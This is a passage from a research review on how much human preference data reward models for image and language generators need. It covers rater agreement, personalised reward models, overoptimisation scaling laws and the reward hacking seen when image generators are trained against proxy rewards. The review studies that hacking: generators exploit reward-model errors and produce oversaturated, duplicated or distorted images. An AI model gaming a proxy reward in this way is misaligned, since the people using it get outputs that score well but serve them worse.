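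*Reviving The Classics* (2025) compares several selection rules on a dataset of helpful conversations, with language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. It measures how well the resulting reward model ranks answers and how good its best-of-n choices are. The rules it proposes did better when annotators labelled small batches, so that the reward model could learn from each batch before selecting the next. In a large batch, the model selects every pair before it is updated, and many of the pairs may address the same weakness.

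But small batches are more work to organise. When Ziegler and colleagues collected summaries continuously, a fault in the labelling, the reward model or the generator could stop the whole process. By the time they identified a poor rater, some of that person's choices had already been used in training. They concluded that moderately large batches would be a better compromise. Selected pairs also make a poor test set because they include too many difficult cases. A developer still has to label a random sample to measure accuracy on typical pairs.

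For images, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, selected from pairs that people had already labelled. Their method, FiFA, gives each pair in the second version of Pick-a-Pic a score with three parts:

score = margin + α · prompt quality + γ · log(distance to similar prompts)

The margin is the difference between the rewards that PickScore, an existing reward model, gives the two images. A language model rates the prompt's quality, including whether it is clear and harmless. The last part favours prompts unlike the others in the dataset. α and γ set the weight of each part. FiFA keeps the pairs with the highest scores, normally at most five per prompt.

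The parts about prompts are needed because selecting for a large margin alone lowered the average quality rating from 6.8 to 5.7 out of 10 and reduced the variety of words in the prompts.

Yang and colleagues then trained the image generator directly on the selected pairs, without a separate reward model. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred image in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original generator. With 0.5% of the data, or about 4,000 pairs, training took less than 1% of the computing time needed for the full dataset. People preferred the resulting images 17% more than those from a generator trained on all the data. Harmful images for neutral prompts also fell by more than half.

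FiFA saves computing time but no human labels, because PickScore had to be trained on more than half a million comparisons before it could calculate the margins. The experiment also does not show that 4,000 pairs would be enough to train a reward model. Most pairs in Pick-a-Pic have small margins, often because the two images differ only in style, and a reward model trained without such pairs might be bad at judging them.

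FiFA's margin doesn't depend on which image the person chose, so a developer who already has a reward model could calculate it for unlabelled images and pay for labels only on the selected pairs. This would give clean data for training a generator, but the existing reward model could have predicted most of the labels. Improving the reward model requires pairs that it gets wrong or is uncertain about, which the margin tends to exclude.

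## How does agreement among raters change the number?

Two people who judge the same pair of images or answers often choose differently. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which both choose the same candidate, so two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. Most rates measured for preference data lie between 65% and 80%. A reward model can learn less from each label when the rate is lower, but how much less depends on why people disagree.

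### Measured rates

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing who the raters were and what they judged. Stiennon and colleagues compared hired raters and researchers judging summaries, and Xu and colleagues did the same for images. In *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), Wu, Hao and colleagues had ten annotators rank each group of test images in the HPS v2 dataset, which gives a separate agreement rate for each pair of image generators. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices.

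| Candidates | Who is compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Two hired raters | 72% |
| | Rater and researcher | 77% |
| | Two researchers | 73% |
| Images (Xu and colleagues) | Two annotators | 65.3% |
| | Annotator and researcher | 65.3% |
| | Two researchers | 71.2% |
| Images (Kirstain and colleagues) | User and outside judge | 68.0%, where guessing gives 56.8% |
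| Images (Wu and colleagues) | Two annotators | 61.6% to 93.1%, depending on the generators |
| Chatbot answers (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | One person, three days apart | 68.0% |

The 77% and 73% agreement rates for summaries come from pairs produced by a single generator. Over the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. The ImageReward rates come from only 40 prompts with 778 pairs, so the six-point gap between researchers and annotators may be due to chance. For HPS v2, average agreement across all 45 pairings is about 78%.

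Screening raters and allowing ties both raise the measured agreement. Stiennon and colleagues kept only raters who agreed with them often enough, and left out comparisons on which the rater or the researcher had no preference. Wu and colleagues had applicants rank 300 groups of images and hired 61% of the applicants, including some with low scores who could explain their choices. Pick-a-Pic allows ties. Suppose two raters agree on 75% of clear pairs but can only guess on a fifth of all pairs. Their agreement rate is 70% if they must choose every time and 75% if they can skip the guesses, even though their judgement is the same. Pick-a-Pic's 68.0% would be roughly 63% on a scale where guessing gives 50%.

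Some published figures can't be compared directly. Ma and colleagues report a "convergence" of 76.5% for their own data and 59.9% for HPS v2. Annotators agree about 78% of the time on the HPS v2 test set, so convergence must measure something other than agreement between annotators. Xu and colleagues report that an annotator matches the majority of annotators only 53.9% of the time. A person should match the majority more often than they match another individual, so this figure is probably an error or was calculated with ties handled differently.

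The agreement reported for Pick-a-Pic looks suspiciously high. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) found that users agreed on 94.4% of the 12,487 training pairs labelled by different users, and on all 2,714 such pairs in the validation and test sets. *PAL* attributes this to strict instructions, but Pick-a-Pic's users just chose the image they liked. Duplicate records seem a likelier explanation.

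Gooding and Mansoor (2023) report in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Bai and colleagues found poor agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers when they rated open conversation.

### What disagreement costs

Suppose most people hold the same view of each pair, and each rater departs from that view with probability q, independently of the others and equally often on every pair. Two raters then agree if both hold the majority view or both depart from it, so the agreement rate is

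a = (1 − q)² + q²

which can be rearranged to (1 − 2q)² = 2a − 1.

The quantity 1 − 2q is the majority's lead as a share of all votes. It is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the votes split evenly. Disagreement shrinks the signal in the labels by this factor, while their random scatter stays about the same. Since the effect of the scatter falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons, the number needed grows by

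1/(1 − 2q)² = 1/(2a − 1)

| Agreement rate a | Chance q of departing from the majority | Comparisons needed, relative to perfect labels | Best accuracy against one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 5.0 times | 72% |
| 65.3% (ImageReward's annotators) | 22% | 3.3 times | 78% |
| 73% (summaries) | 16% | 2.2 times | 84% |
| 80% | 11% | 1.7 times | 89% |

At these rates, images would need about one and a half times as many comparisons as summaries. The estimate is rough because the factor changes quickly when agreement is low. Xu and colleagues report agreement of 65.3%, plus or minus 5.6 points, and over that range the factor goes from 2.4 to 5.2.

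Multiplying the counts from the square-root rule by these factors would account for disagreement twice. Those counts assume the Bradley–Terry model, which already treats each choice as partly random.

Under the same assumptions, the last column gives the accuracy of a model that always picks the majority's candidate. Such a model is wrong only when the rater departs from the majority, so its accuracy is 1 − q. This is higher than the agreement rate because two raters both make errors and the model makes none. A reward model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is therefore as good as one more rater, but may still be able to improve. HPS v2, for instance, reaches 83.3% on a test set where two annotators agree about 78% of the time, though the test labels combine ten rankings and so may be cleaner than one person's choices.

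The ceiling is lower if disagreement is concentrated in some of the pairs. In the extreme case, people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. No model can do better than chance on an even split, so the best possible accuracy equals the agreement rate. The true ceiling lies between the two values, at 73% to 84% for summaries and 65% to 78% for ImageReward's images. ImageReward's accuracy of 65.1% could therefore be close to the limit or well below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

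The factor for the number of comparisons doesn't change in the extreme case where some pairs have a clear winner and raters choose at random on the rest. If 46% of pairs have a clear winner, two raters agree 73% of the time (on all of those pairs and half of the others), and a developer needs 1/0.46, or about 2.2, times as many pairs to get the same number with a clear winner.

### Close candidates and careless raters

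Agreement varies widely between pairs. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from an early generator called GLIDE, but only 65.2% of the time when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. By the formula, the first kind of pair needs 1.2 times as many comparisons as it would with perfect labels, and the second needs 3.3 times as many. The annotators and their instructions were the same for both kinds, so neither explains the lower agreement.

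Summaries show the same pattern. Two researchers agreed about 80% of the time when they compared a human-written summary with one from a simple generator, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from a single generator trained with reinforcement learning.

This undermines the comparison between the two domains. ImageReward's images came mainly from Stable Diffusion and its variants, so its 65.3% is best compared with the 65.2% for two versions of Stable Diffusion. For summaries from a single generator, agreement ranges from about 65% to 77%. Text may still have a small advantage, but much of the apparent gap between 65% and 73% could come from how similar the candidates were.

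Low agreement matters less when raters split because two images are equally good, since the user loses nothing whichever image the reward model picks. The same split is a more serious problem if half the raters missed an error in one of two text answers.

Carelessness is another source of noise, and it depends more on the rater than on the pair being compared. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models each annotator as sometimes attentive and sometimes choosing at random. If 20% of labels are random, the majority's lead shrinks to 80% of its former size, and the developer needs 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many comparisons. A second version of the model multiplies the difference in reward by a number between 0 and 1 for each annotator. An annotator at 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, and one at 0 guesses. This number has the same role as the rater's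 skill in the calculation by Sun and colleagues.

When the researchers discussed their comparisons of summaries, most of their disagreement disappeared and agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that they had often overlooked something and recognised it once a colleague pointed it out, though some may just have given in.

### Random error and lasting differences of taste

Collecting more comparisons from the same rater averages out mistakes caused by tiredness, but it doesn't remove a lasting preference for bright colours.

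*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. If a different, randomly chosen person judged each pair, differences of taste would behave like random error, and the reward model would learn the population's average preference. But actual projects often hire a few dozen people and ask each for hundreds or thousands of judgements.

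Suppose 60% of users prefer muted colours and 40% bright ones. In a random group of five raters, there is a 32% chance that most prefer bright colours. In a group of 51, the chance is about 7%.

Even if a single reward model predicts the majority's preference perfectly, 40% of users still get colours they like less. Only a model that takes into account which user is asking can do better for them.

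To separate error from taste, a developer can ask people to judge the same pairs again. Call the rate at which people agree with themselves s, and the rate at which two people agree a. If people's choices vary randomly but their tastes are identical, s and a are equal. If tastes differ, s is higher. The share of their repeatable preferences that people have in common is then

(2a − 1)/(2s − 1)

For example, if ImageReward's annotators had made the same choice 75% of the time when shown the same pair again, the share would be 0.306/0.5, or about 61%, and the other 39% would be personal taste.

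With 68.0% self-agreement on chatbot answers, the earlier formula implies that random error alone would keep any model's accuracy below about 80%, even if the model were built for one person. People were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much better" (73.9%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%), and the researchers used only the "much better" comparisons for testing. Three days is long enough for someone to forget an answer or change their mind about what they want. The overall figure comes from 75 comparisons by ten people, so its standard error is at least five points. The answers concerned how a chatbot should use facts it remembers about someone, so the figure doesn't show how consistent people are about pictures.

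### Models for groups and individuals

Few users provide enough comparisons to train a reward model on their choices alone. Pick-a-Pic's training set has an average of 133 comparisons per user, but the number varies widely between users. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which fits personal rewards to real choices, therefore uses only the 631 people with the most comparisons, about a seventh of the contributors. It sets aside 50 comparisons from each of them for testing.

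PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, reduces what has to be learned about each person. A small network places every output at a point in a shared space, using features from a pretrained backbone. Each user has an ideal point in that space, and an output gets a higher reward the closer it lies to it. PAL learns K typical ideal points, called prototypes, from everyone's comparisons together, and describes each user as a mixture of them:

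ideal point of user i = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Here p₁ to p_K are the prototypes, and the user's weights w₁ to w_K are at least zero and add up to one. For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights. Another version of PAL lets the ideal depend on the prompt, since someone may like bright colours in a cartoon but not in a portrait.

In *PAL*, a revised version of the same work, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of comparisons per user then grows roughly in proportion to K, the number of prototypes. An earlier bound without prototypes grows with D, the number of features. The difference is large with five prototypes and 768 features. However, their result for known users also requires the number of users to grow with D², which is about 590,000 for 768 features, more than a hundred times the number of users in Pick-a-Pic. The method may work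 with far fewer users, but this theory doesn't guarantee it.

On Reddit summaries, with ten comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted that user's other choices 91.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% for users in the training data. With 20 comparisons, accuracy was about the same for both groups. In a simulation with users spread between several prototypes, closing the gap took about 40 comparisons per new user.

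These numbers are probably optimistic for real people. The labels in the summary test were based on the length of the summaries rather than on human choices, with a majority of users preferring longer ones and a minority shorter ones. PAL only had to find out which of these two groups a person belonged to. This takes more comparisons when people choose less consistently. If someone picks the longer summary 90% of the time, three comparisons are enough to identify their preference with at least 95% certainty. At 70% it takes about 15, and at 60% about 65.

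On real human labels for the same kind of summaries, the first version of PAL gained almost nothing from more prototypes. Accuracy on known users was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues argue that the original project had screened out differences of taste by keeping only raters who agreed with the researchers. That is plausible, but a model with less than 60% accuracy may also be too weak to detect such differences. They also warn that modelling diverse preferences can lower accuracy if each user provides too few comparisons. PAL can't represent a new user whose taste isn't a mixture of its prototypes, however many comparisons that person provides.

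### Several labels on one pair, or one label on several pairs

Suppose a developer can afford 30,000 labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that an annotated pair costs $0.10 to $0.70, so the budget would be $3,000 to $21,000. The developer can collect one label on each of 30,000 pairs, or three labels on each of 10,000 pairs and keep the majority's choice.

If every pair is equally noisy and raters agree 73% of the time, a single rater is right 84% of the time and a majority of three is right 93% of the time. But the 30,000 single labels are worth about 13,800 perfect ones, while the 10,000 majority labels are worth only about 7,400. At 65.3% agreement, the figures are about 9,200 and 5,600. Labeling new pairs is better in both cases, and it also covers more prompts. Repeating labels doesn't save reading time, because each of the three raters has to read the prompt.

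Part of the disadvantage comes from reducing three votes to one label. A developer who keeps the votes can train the model to distinguish a 2–1 split from a 3–0 split, which recovers some of the lost information.

Stiennon and colleagues found that, on pairs with enough labels, the majority of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. If raters were equally likely to err on every pair, the majority would have agreed 78% of the time. If all disagreement came from pairs on which raters were evenly divided, a majority vote wouldn't have helped. Much of the disagreement about summaries was therefore probably individual error that extra labels could correct. The researchers still usually collected only one label per pair so they could cover more pairs.

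Wu and colleagues made the same choice for training, where one annotator ranked each group of four images. Ma and colleagues instead kept only pairs on which many raters produced a clear winner. This gives very clean labels but removes close comparisons.

Gooding and Mansoor tested what such a selection does to a language reward model. They took pairs of summaries that several of Stiennon and colleagues' raters had judged. On one pair the votes split 11 to 11, and on another all 22 raters chose the same summary. They then built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each and used them to train the same backbone with 13 billion parameters:

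- The pairs with the highest agreement
- The pairs with the lowest agreement
- A mixture that matched the range of agreement in the original data
- A random sample

Training on the mixture gave the highest accuracy on 1,267 random test pairs, and training on the low-agreement set gave clearly the lowest. When the models' scores were compared with expert ratings of news summaries, the high-agreement model correlated best with ratings of factual consistency, at 0.75 (rank correlation) compared with 0.35 for the mixture. The mixture correlated best with ratings of how well a summary chose important content, at 0.74 compared with 0.51 for the high-agreement model. Pairs with an obvious winner may mostly teach a model to spot obvious faults, while judging which details matter seems to require harder comparisons. One experiment with 2,000 comparisons per set can't establish this for larger datasets,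 but it is a reason to keep some of the pairs on which raters disagree.

Repeated labels are more useful for checking raters and for understanding a test set. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool, so they could measure agreement and show raters where they differed from others. In a test set, several labels per pair show which pairs have a clear winner and how high accuracy could go. If the only aim is to find the better of two reward models, it is better to collect single labels on more pairs, for the same arithmetical reason as in training.

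This arithmetic doesn't include the error from differences in taste, which depends on the number of raters. Spreading the 30,000 labels over 300 people instead of 30 means paying to train 270 more raters, but it cuts the typical gap between the group's average taste and the population's by about two-thirds.

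## How much data is needed before a generator can be trained against the reward model?

A reward model that predicts most held-out choices correctly can still make a generator worse, because training pushes the generator towards outputs the reward model overrates. In experiments with machine labels, reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, additional data made further optimisation worthwhile, but the benefit grew very slowly.

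Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy reward model picked the answer it scored highest from a language model's attempts, and a much larger gold reward model, standing in for people, scored the pick. Both models' scores are scaled so that the language model's answers average zero over all prompts. From 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about the swirling air in a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. A random test pair would rarely contain that answer, but a search through 100 answers found it. From 30,000, the proxy happened to pick a better answer again, so the effect of searching through more answers is only clear in averages over many prompts.

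### The 2,000-comparison threshold

The gold model in these experiments was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on different amounts of the rest.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A model that gives both answers a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.693. Averaged over model sizes, the loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. To check whether the small datasets gave too few training steps, the researchers trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times. The loss was 0.684, and the gold score of the selected answers didn't change. Training on 8,000 different comparisons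 instead improved the gold score substantially.

Larger proxy reward models generally improved faster once they had enough data, but they didn't pass the threshold with substantially less data than small ones. Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of their internal findings and may be an artifact of their setup, so a strong backbone might need fewer than 2,000 comparisons.

Above the threshold, more data raised the best gold score and reduced overoptimisation. For best-of-n, the gold score follows the formula

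R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If better training halved β and left α unchanged, the peak would be twice as high and the generator could move to four times the KL divergence before quality fell. For reinforcement learning, βd becomes β log d. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

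However, α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy, so these experiments don't give a formula for the number of comparisons needed. They provide weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more data or more parameters. Held-out loss may therefore help compare two similar reward models, even though it doesn't show where quality will peak.

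Collecting labels in rounds can also delay the decline, as it did for Yoon and colleagues with unwanted faces. Suppose a developer splits the same total distance d into k equal parts and trains a new reward model before each part. If α and β stay the same in every round, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. But each round needs new comparisons, and the researchers did not test this prediction.

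### A law for data and optimisation together

Aouad and colleagues ask how much reward any method could gain from M comparisons if the generator's KL divergence may not exceed K. They find that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Their upper bound is

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among possible outputs, and p is the share of them that would suit a given prompt. In the model, rewards are normally distributed and independent of one another.

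The first of the proof's two parts shows how K limits the generator's improvement. A generator with no information about rewards produces outputs of average quality. To do better, it has to make good outputs more likely, which increases its KL divergence. With normally distributed rewards, raising the average by t standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least t²/2, so if the divergence can't exceed K, the average can rise by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

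The second limit comes from M, the number of comparisons. These involve at most 2M different outputs, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Nothing is known about unlabelled outputs, so their expected reward is the average. Even someone who knew the exact reward of every labelled output could do no better than pick the best suitable one. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Here N is about 2pM, which is why the limit depends on the logarithm of M. Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the bound.

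The researchers also construct a case that comes close to the bound. They compare every pair among about √(2M) outputs once, which gives a complete ranking. When M and K are large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound, even if the labels are noisy.

The table shows the bound for two values of p, with the gain measured in standard deviations. The useful budget is the value of K beyond which the bound stops rising.

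| Comparisons M | Useful budget, p = 1 | Greatest gain, p = 1 | Useful budget, p = 0.01 | Greatest gain, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 3,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 4.2 |

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M only from 2.5 to 3.6, so the attainable gain becomes about 1.4 times as large. If just 1% of the labelled outputs suit any one prompt, the gain becomes about 1.8 times as large, which is still small for 500 times as much data.

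The optimisation budget should grow just as slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons adds 0.69 to log M, which justifies raising K by 0.69. In best-of-n, this means choosing from about twice as many candidates. A developer who doubles the data and also doubles the KL divergence will probably train past the peak.

### How well the law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and grouped 600 answers to each prompt into 300 pairs for comparison. Each proxy then chose from up to 8,192 candidate answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any number of candidates.

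With noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak score (R²). For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for plain log M, 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Returns therefore clearly diminish quickly, but the two logarithmic fits were too close to distinguish for this proxy. Statistical tests favoured the square root of log M for the two larger proxies. Under plain log M, 500 times the data would double the gain, whereas under the square root of log M it would raise the gain 1.4 times. The fitted curves also include a free constant, so the measured gains needn't grow by exactly these factors.

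The good fit casts some doubt on a universal threshold at 2,000 comparisons. The ten proxies behind the 99.2% figure were evenly spaced in √(log M), so about three were trained on 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If those three had learned almost nothing, the curve would have been flat at the start and the fit would probably have been worse. The proxies' backbones were also several years newer than the GPT-3 models in the earlier experiments.

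M grew only because the researchers added prompts. The smallest dataset had 300 comparisons for each of two prompts, and the largest had 300 for each of 1,000. Real datasets usually have far fewer comparisons per prompt and many more prompts. Since a reward model generally learns more from new prompts than from extra judgements on old ones, 600 comparisons from 600 prompts might work much better than 600 from two. The experiment also doesn't show the effect of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

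A more basic gap between the proof and the test is that the proof assumes labels provide no information about outputs that nobody compared, while every answer in the test was new. The proxies could therefore choose well only by generalising from similar answers, so the results support the shape of the law more than its explanation. The bound is also not a strict limit for real reward models. If the reward depended on only 100 known features, for example, enough comparisons would determine all their weights, and K alone would then limit the gain.

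The researchers didn't train a generator in this test either. Besides using best-of-n, they imitated reinforcement learning with a KL penalty by giving more weight to high-scoring answers from a fixed pool. The law fitted about equally well, but a generator in training can produce outputs that would hardly ever appear in such a pool.

### Overoptimisation in image generators

Papers on images usually call overoptimisation "reward hacking". The closest counterpart to the language curves is in *ROCM*, by Shekhar and Zhang (2025). They trained a consistency model, an image generator that needs only a few steps, and repeated the training with KL penalties of different strengths to keep it close to the original. With a strong penalty, the reward model's predictions nearly matched actual human preference. As they weakened the penalty, both rose at first, but the prediction rose faster. Eventually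 human preference peaked and fell while the prediction kept rising. They don't explain how they measured human preference here, so the position of the peak is uncertain. They compare the pattern to what Stiennon and colleagues saw with summaries, where the reward model had learned from human comparisons.

The problem also appeared in other reward models' scores. When Shekhar and Zhang trained against HPS v2, the average ImageReward score was 0.30 without a KL penalty and 0.65 with one. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence and had the same effect as stopping early. But the image experiments compared penalties after the same number of training steps, so a stronger penalty also meant less drift. Stopping the unpenalised run earlier might have given a similar result.

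Overoptimised images are often easy to recognise. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which is not a diffusion model, against several rewards. Training against HPS v2 produced oversaturated colours and images that matched their prompts less well. Several quality measures collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. Rewards for matching the prompt led to simpler scenes with less variety. With every reward, the generator also produced duplicated limbs and distorted objects. Combining HPS v2 with an object detector helped only partly.

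Diffusion models have similar problems. *VARD* (2025) reports that without a KL penalty, images lost fidelity as the reward increased. It measured fidelity by comparing the images with the original generator's, so some of the loss may be a change of style. *ImageReFL* (2025) found that training a generator directly on a reward made its images too similar to one another, and the paper's user study, with 20 participants and 4,800 votes, supports this. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) also names lost diversity as one of the most serious effects.

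Collecting more of the usual comparisons is unlikely to prevent this loss of diversity, because an ordinary reward model scores one image at a time and gives the tenth near-identical portrait the same high score as the first. Preventing the loss requires a penalty for drifting from the original generator or a reward for variety across images.

### Whether more image data helps

A search found no image study that varies the number of human judgements used to train a reward model and then optimises a generator against it. Two recent papers instead vary the amount of data used to train the generator. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) does this for a generator trained directly on preference pairs, normally 512, without a separate reward model. *CRAFT* (2026) starts with 2,312 images selected by existing reward models and gets the best results by training on the top 100. Neither paper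 shows how many human judgements a reward model needs.

Ma and colleagues report less overoptimisation with HPSv3 than with the other reward models they tried. They credit both its broader dataset and its vision–language backbone, so it's unclear how much the data contributed. They also trained for only 300 iterations, and problems may appear with longer training.

Generators seem less prone to overoptimisation when trained against larger reward models. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters and found that scores still varied more late in training with the larger ones. Very similar scores suggest that the generator has settled on one type of image, but varied scores don't prove that people like the images, because a generator could exploit several errors at once. The study also varied the instructions and examples given to the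 reward model, but not the amount of preference data.

Some researchers blame the data. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) points out that reward models learn from finite datasets and so can't fit human preferences perfectly. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) attributes the problem to narrow rating criteria and images from outdated generators. If the second explanation is right, another 100,000 comparisons of images from those generators would help little.

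Tests by Hong and colleagues support the second explanation. They used 202 pairs in which only one image had visible structural faults. HPS v2, trained on about 798,000 choices, gave the faultless image a higher score only 53% of the time, about the same as chance. ImageReward, trained on about 130,000 comparisons, did so 68% of the time. The two models have different backbones, but a larger dataset didn't guarantee that a reward model would score faultless images higher.

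To fill this gap, the researchers used about 200 images, some with faults and some without, to refine the written instructions for an existing vision–language model without retraining its weights. The resulting reward model picked the faultless image 80% of the time. Adding it to training with HPS v2 raised the generator's realism score on a benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetics score from 0.61 to 0.55. About 200 examples of the specific error that a generator exploits can therefore be more useful than hundreds of thousands of general preferences.

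Developers can also stop training before quality collapses, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that this does not remove the causes. As of August 2026, *PAST* (2026) describes the problem as unresolved in diffusion models.

### What machine labels leave out

The gold model in each of the two language studies has a single, perfectly consistent opinion, whereas people make mistakes and have different tastes.

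Random mistakes may matter less than expected. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment for the two smaller proxies with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. Two annotators with this error rate would agree 55% to 66% of the time, depending on how the errors were spread over the pairs. That is near or below the lowest rates measured for human raters. The law still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. It also implies that noise matters little once a dataset is large. If noise makes a developer need 2.2 times as many comparisons, as it might for summaries, failing to collect the extra ones lowers log M by only 0.8. Near the threshold, the same factor matters much more, since it would raise the number of comparisons needed from 2,000 to 4,400.

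Collecting more labels does not correct errors that most raters share. If most raters prefer an answer that sounds confident but is wrong, the reward model will only learn this preference more precisely. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They measured the gap between the proxy and its labels, but their design excluded the gap between the labels and what people actually want.

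The gold model may also be too similar to the proxies. In the earlier study, they were all GPT-3 models, so they may have overrated some of the same outputs. The gold score would then understate the damage, and quality as judged by humans might peak sooner. The later study used different model families for gold and proxy, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because language models learn from much of the same text.

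A developer without a gold model has to find the peak by asking people. Distinguishing a generator that wins 55% of comparisons from one that wins 50% takes about 400 comparisons, with an error margin of two standard errors. Checking ten stages of training this way takes 4,000, twice the 2,000-comparison threshold for training the reward model.

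## What have comparisons between image and language feedback shown?

No study found so far compares human judgements of images and text while holding the backbone, label noise and task breadth fixed. The closest studies either use one method in both domains or train one reward model on both kinds of judgement. They show that the same techniques work for images and text, but not which domain needs fewer comparisons. The clearest difference between the domains is how long each comparison takes.

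### One method in two domains

Chen and colleagues tested PAL, which represents each user as a mixture of typical tastes, on Reddit summaries and Pick-a-Pic images. For each, they trained a small network on features from a frozen backbone and compared it with a larger model that other researchers had fine-tuned.

| Test | PAL on a frozen backbone | Larger fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human labels | 59.3% | 61.7% |
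| Pick-a-Pic images, first version | 71.1% | 71.9% |

PAL came close to the larger model in both domains, so frozen features can provide much of the information a reward model needs for text as well as for images. The 12-point gap between the rows is weak evidence of a difference between the domains, because the backbones and datasets also differed in size. The text backbone had about 105 million parameters and the image backbone nearly a billion. Pick-a-Pic also has about nine times as many comparisons as the full summary dataset, and the summary test used only a trimmed version of that dataset.

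In the published version of their work, Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on two datasets with artificial differences in taste. One was the summary test with labels based on length. The other used images with colour filters, where one group of simulated users preferred red tones and the other preferred blue. PAL predicted 92.8% of choices for summaries and 95.2% for images, compared with 58.9% and 75.4% for models that treated all users alike.

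These two tests are the closest to a matched comparison, because both use the same method and determine preferences by a simple rule. But they don't match in backbone or amount of data, and a rule about length or colour is much easier to learn than real human preferences.

The choice of text backbone alone made a large difference. On the length test, PAL reached 79.5% with one frozen backbone and roughly matched the previous best method's 91% with DistilBERT, a small language model. That difference is about as large as the gap between summaries and images in the table. It may arise because some backbones keep little information about a text's length when they condense its meaning into a list of numbers.

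Published accuracies can also mislead if test pairs appear in the training data. Chen and colleagues found that 58% of the pairs without ties in the test set of Pick-a-Pic's second version were also in the first version's training or validation data. When they trained PAL on the first version, it scored 79.3% on these pairs and 70.0% on the rest. Someone comparing published accuracies for images and language could mistake such a nine-point difference for an advantage of images.

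### One reward model for pictures and written answers

A reward model trained on both images and language might need less data from each, because some of what it learns from one could help with the other. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained one vision–language model, UnifiedReward, on about 236,000 samples from existing datasets. The model judges images and videos generated from prompts, as well as written answers to questions about images or videos, but not text-only conversation.

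| What the model judges | Pairs | Candidates scored singly |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 36,000 | 32,700 |
| Written answers about images | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Generated videos | 10,000 | 56,600 |
| Written answers about videos | 17,000 | 34,000 |

UnifiedReward outputs its judgements as text, for example that image 1 is better than image 2, and training makes the correct judgement more likely. Each dataset kept its own rating scale, and the instructions were adjusted to match. Where a dataset included reasons for a judgement, the model learned to write those too.

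They argue that training on one task helps with the others. A model that has learned to check written answers against a picture should be better at noticing when a generated picture leaves out something in the prompt, and a model that can judge single images should be better at judging video frames. They report that joint training helped substantially with each kind of task. They also expected these benefits to make up for the small number of video pairs.

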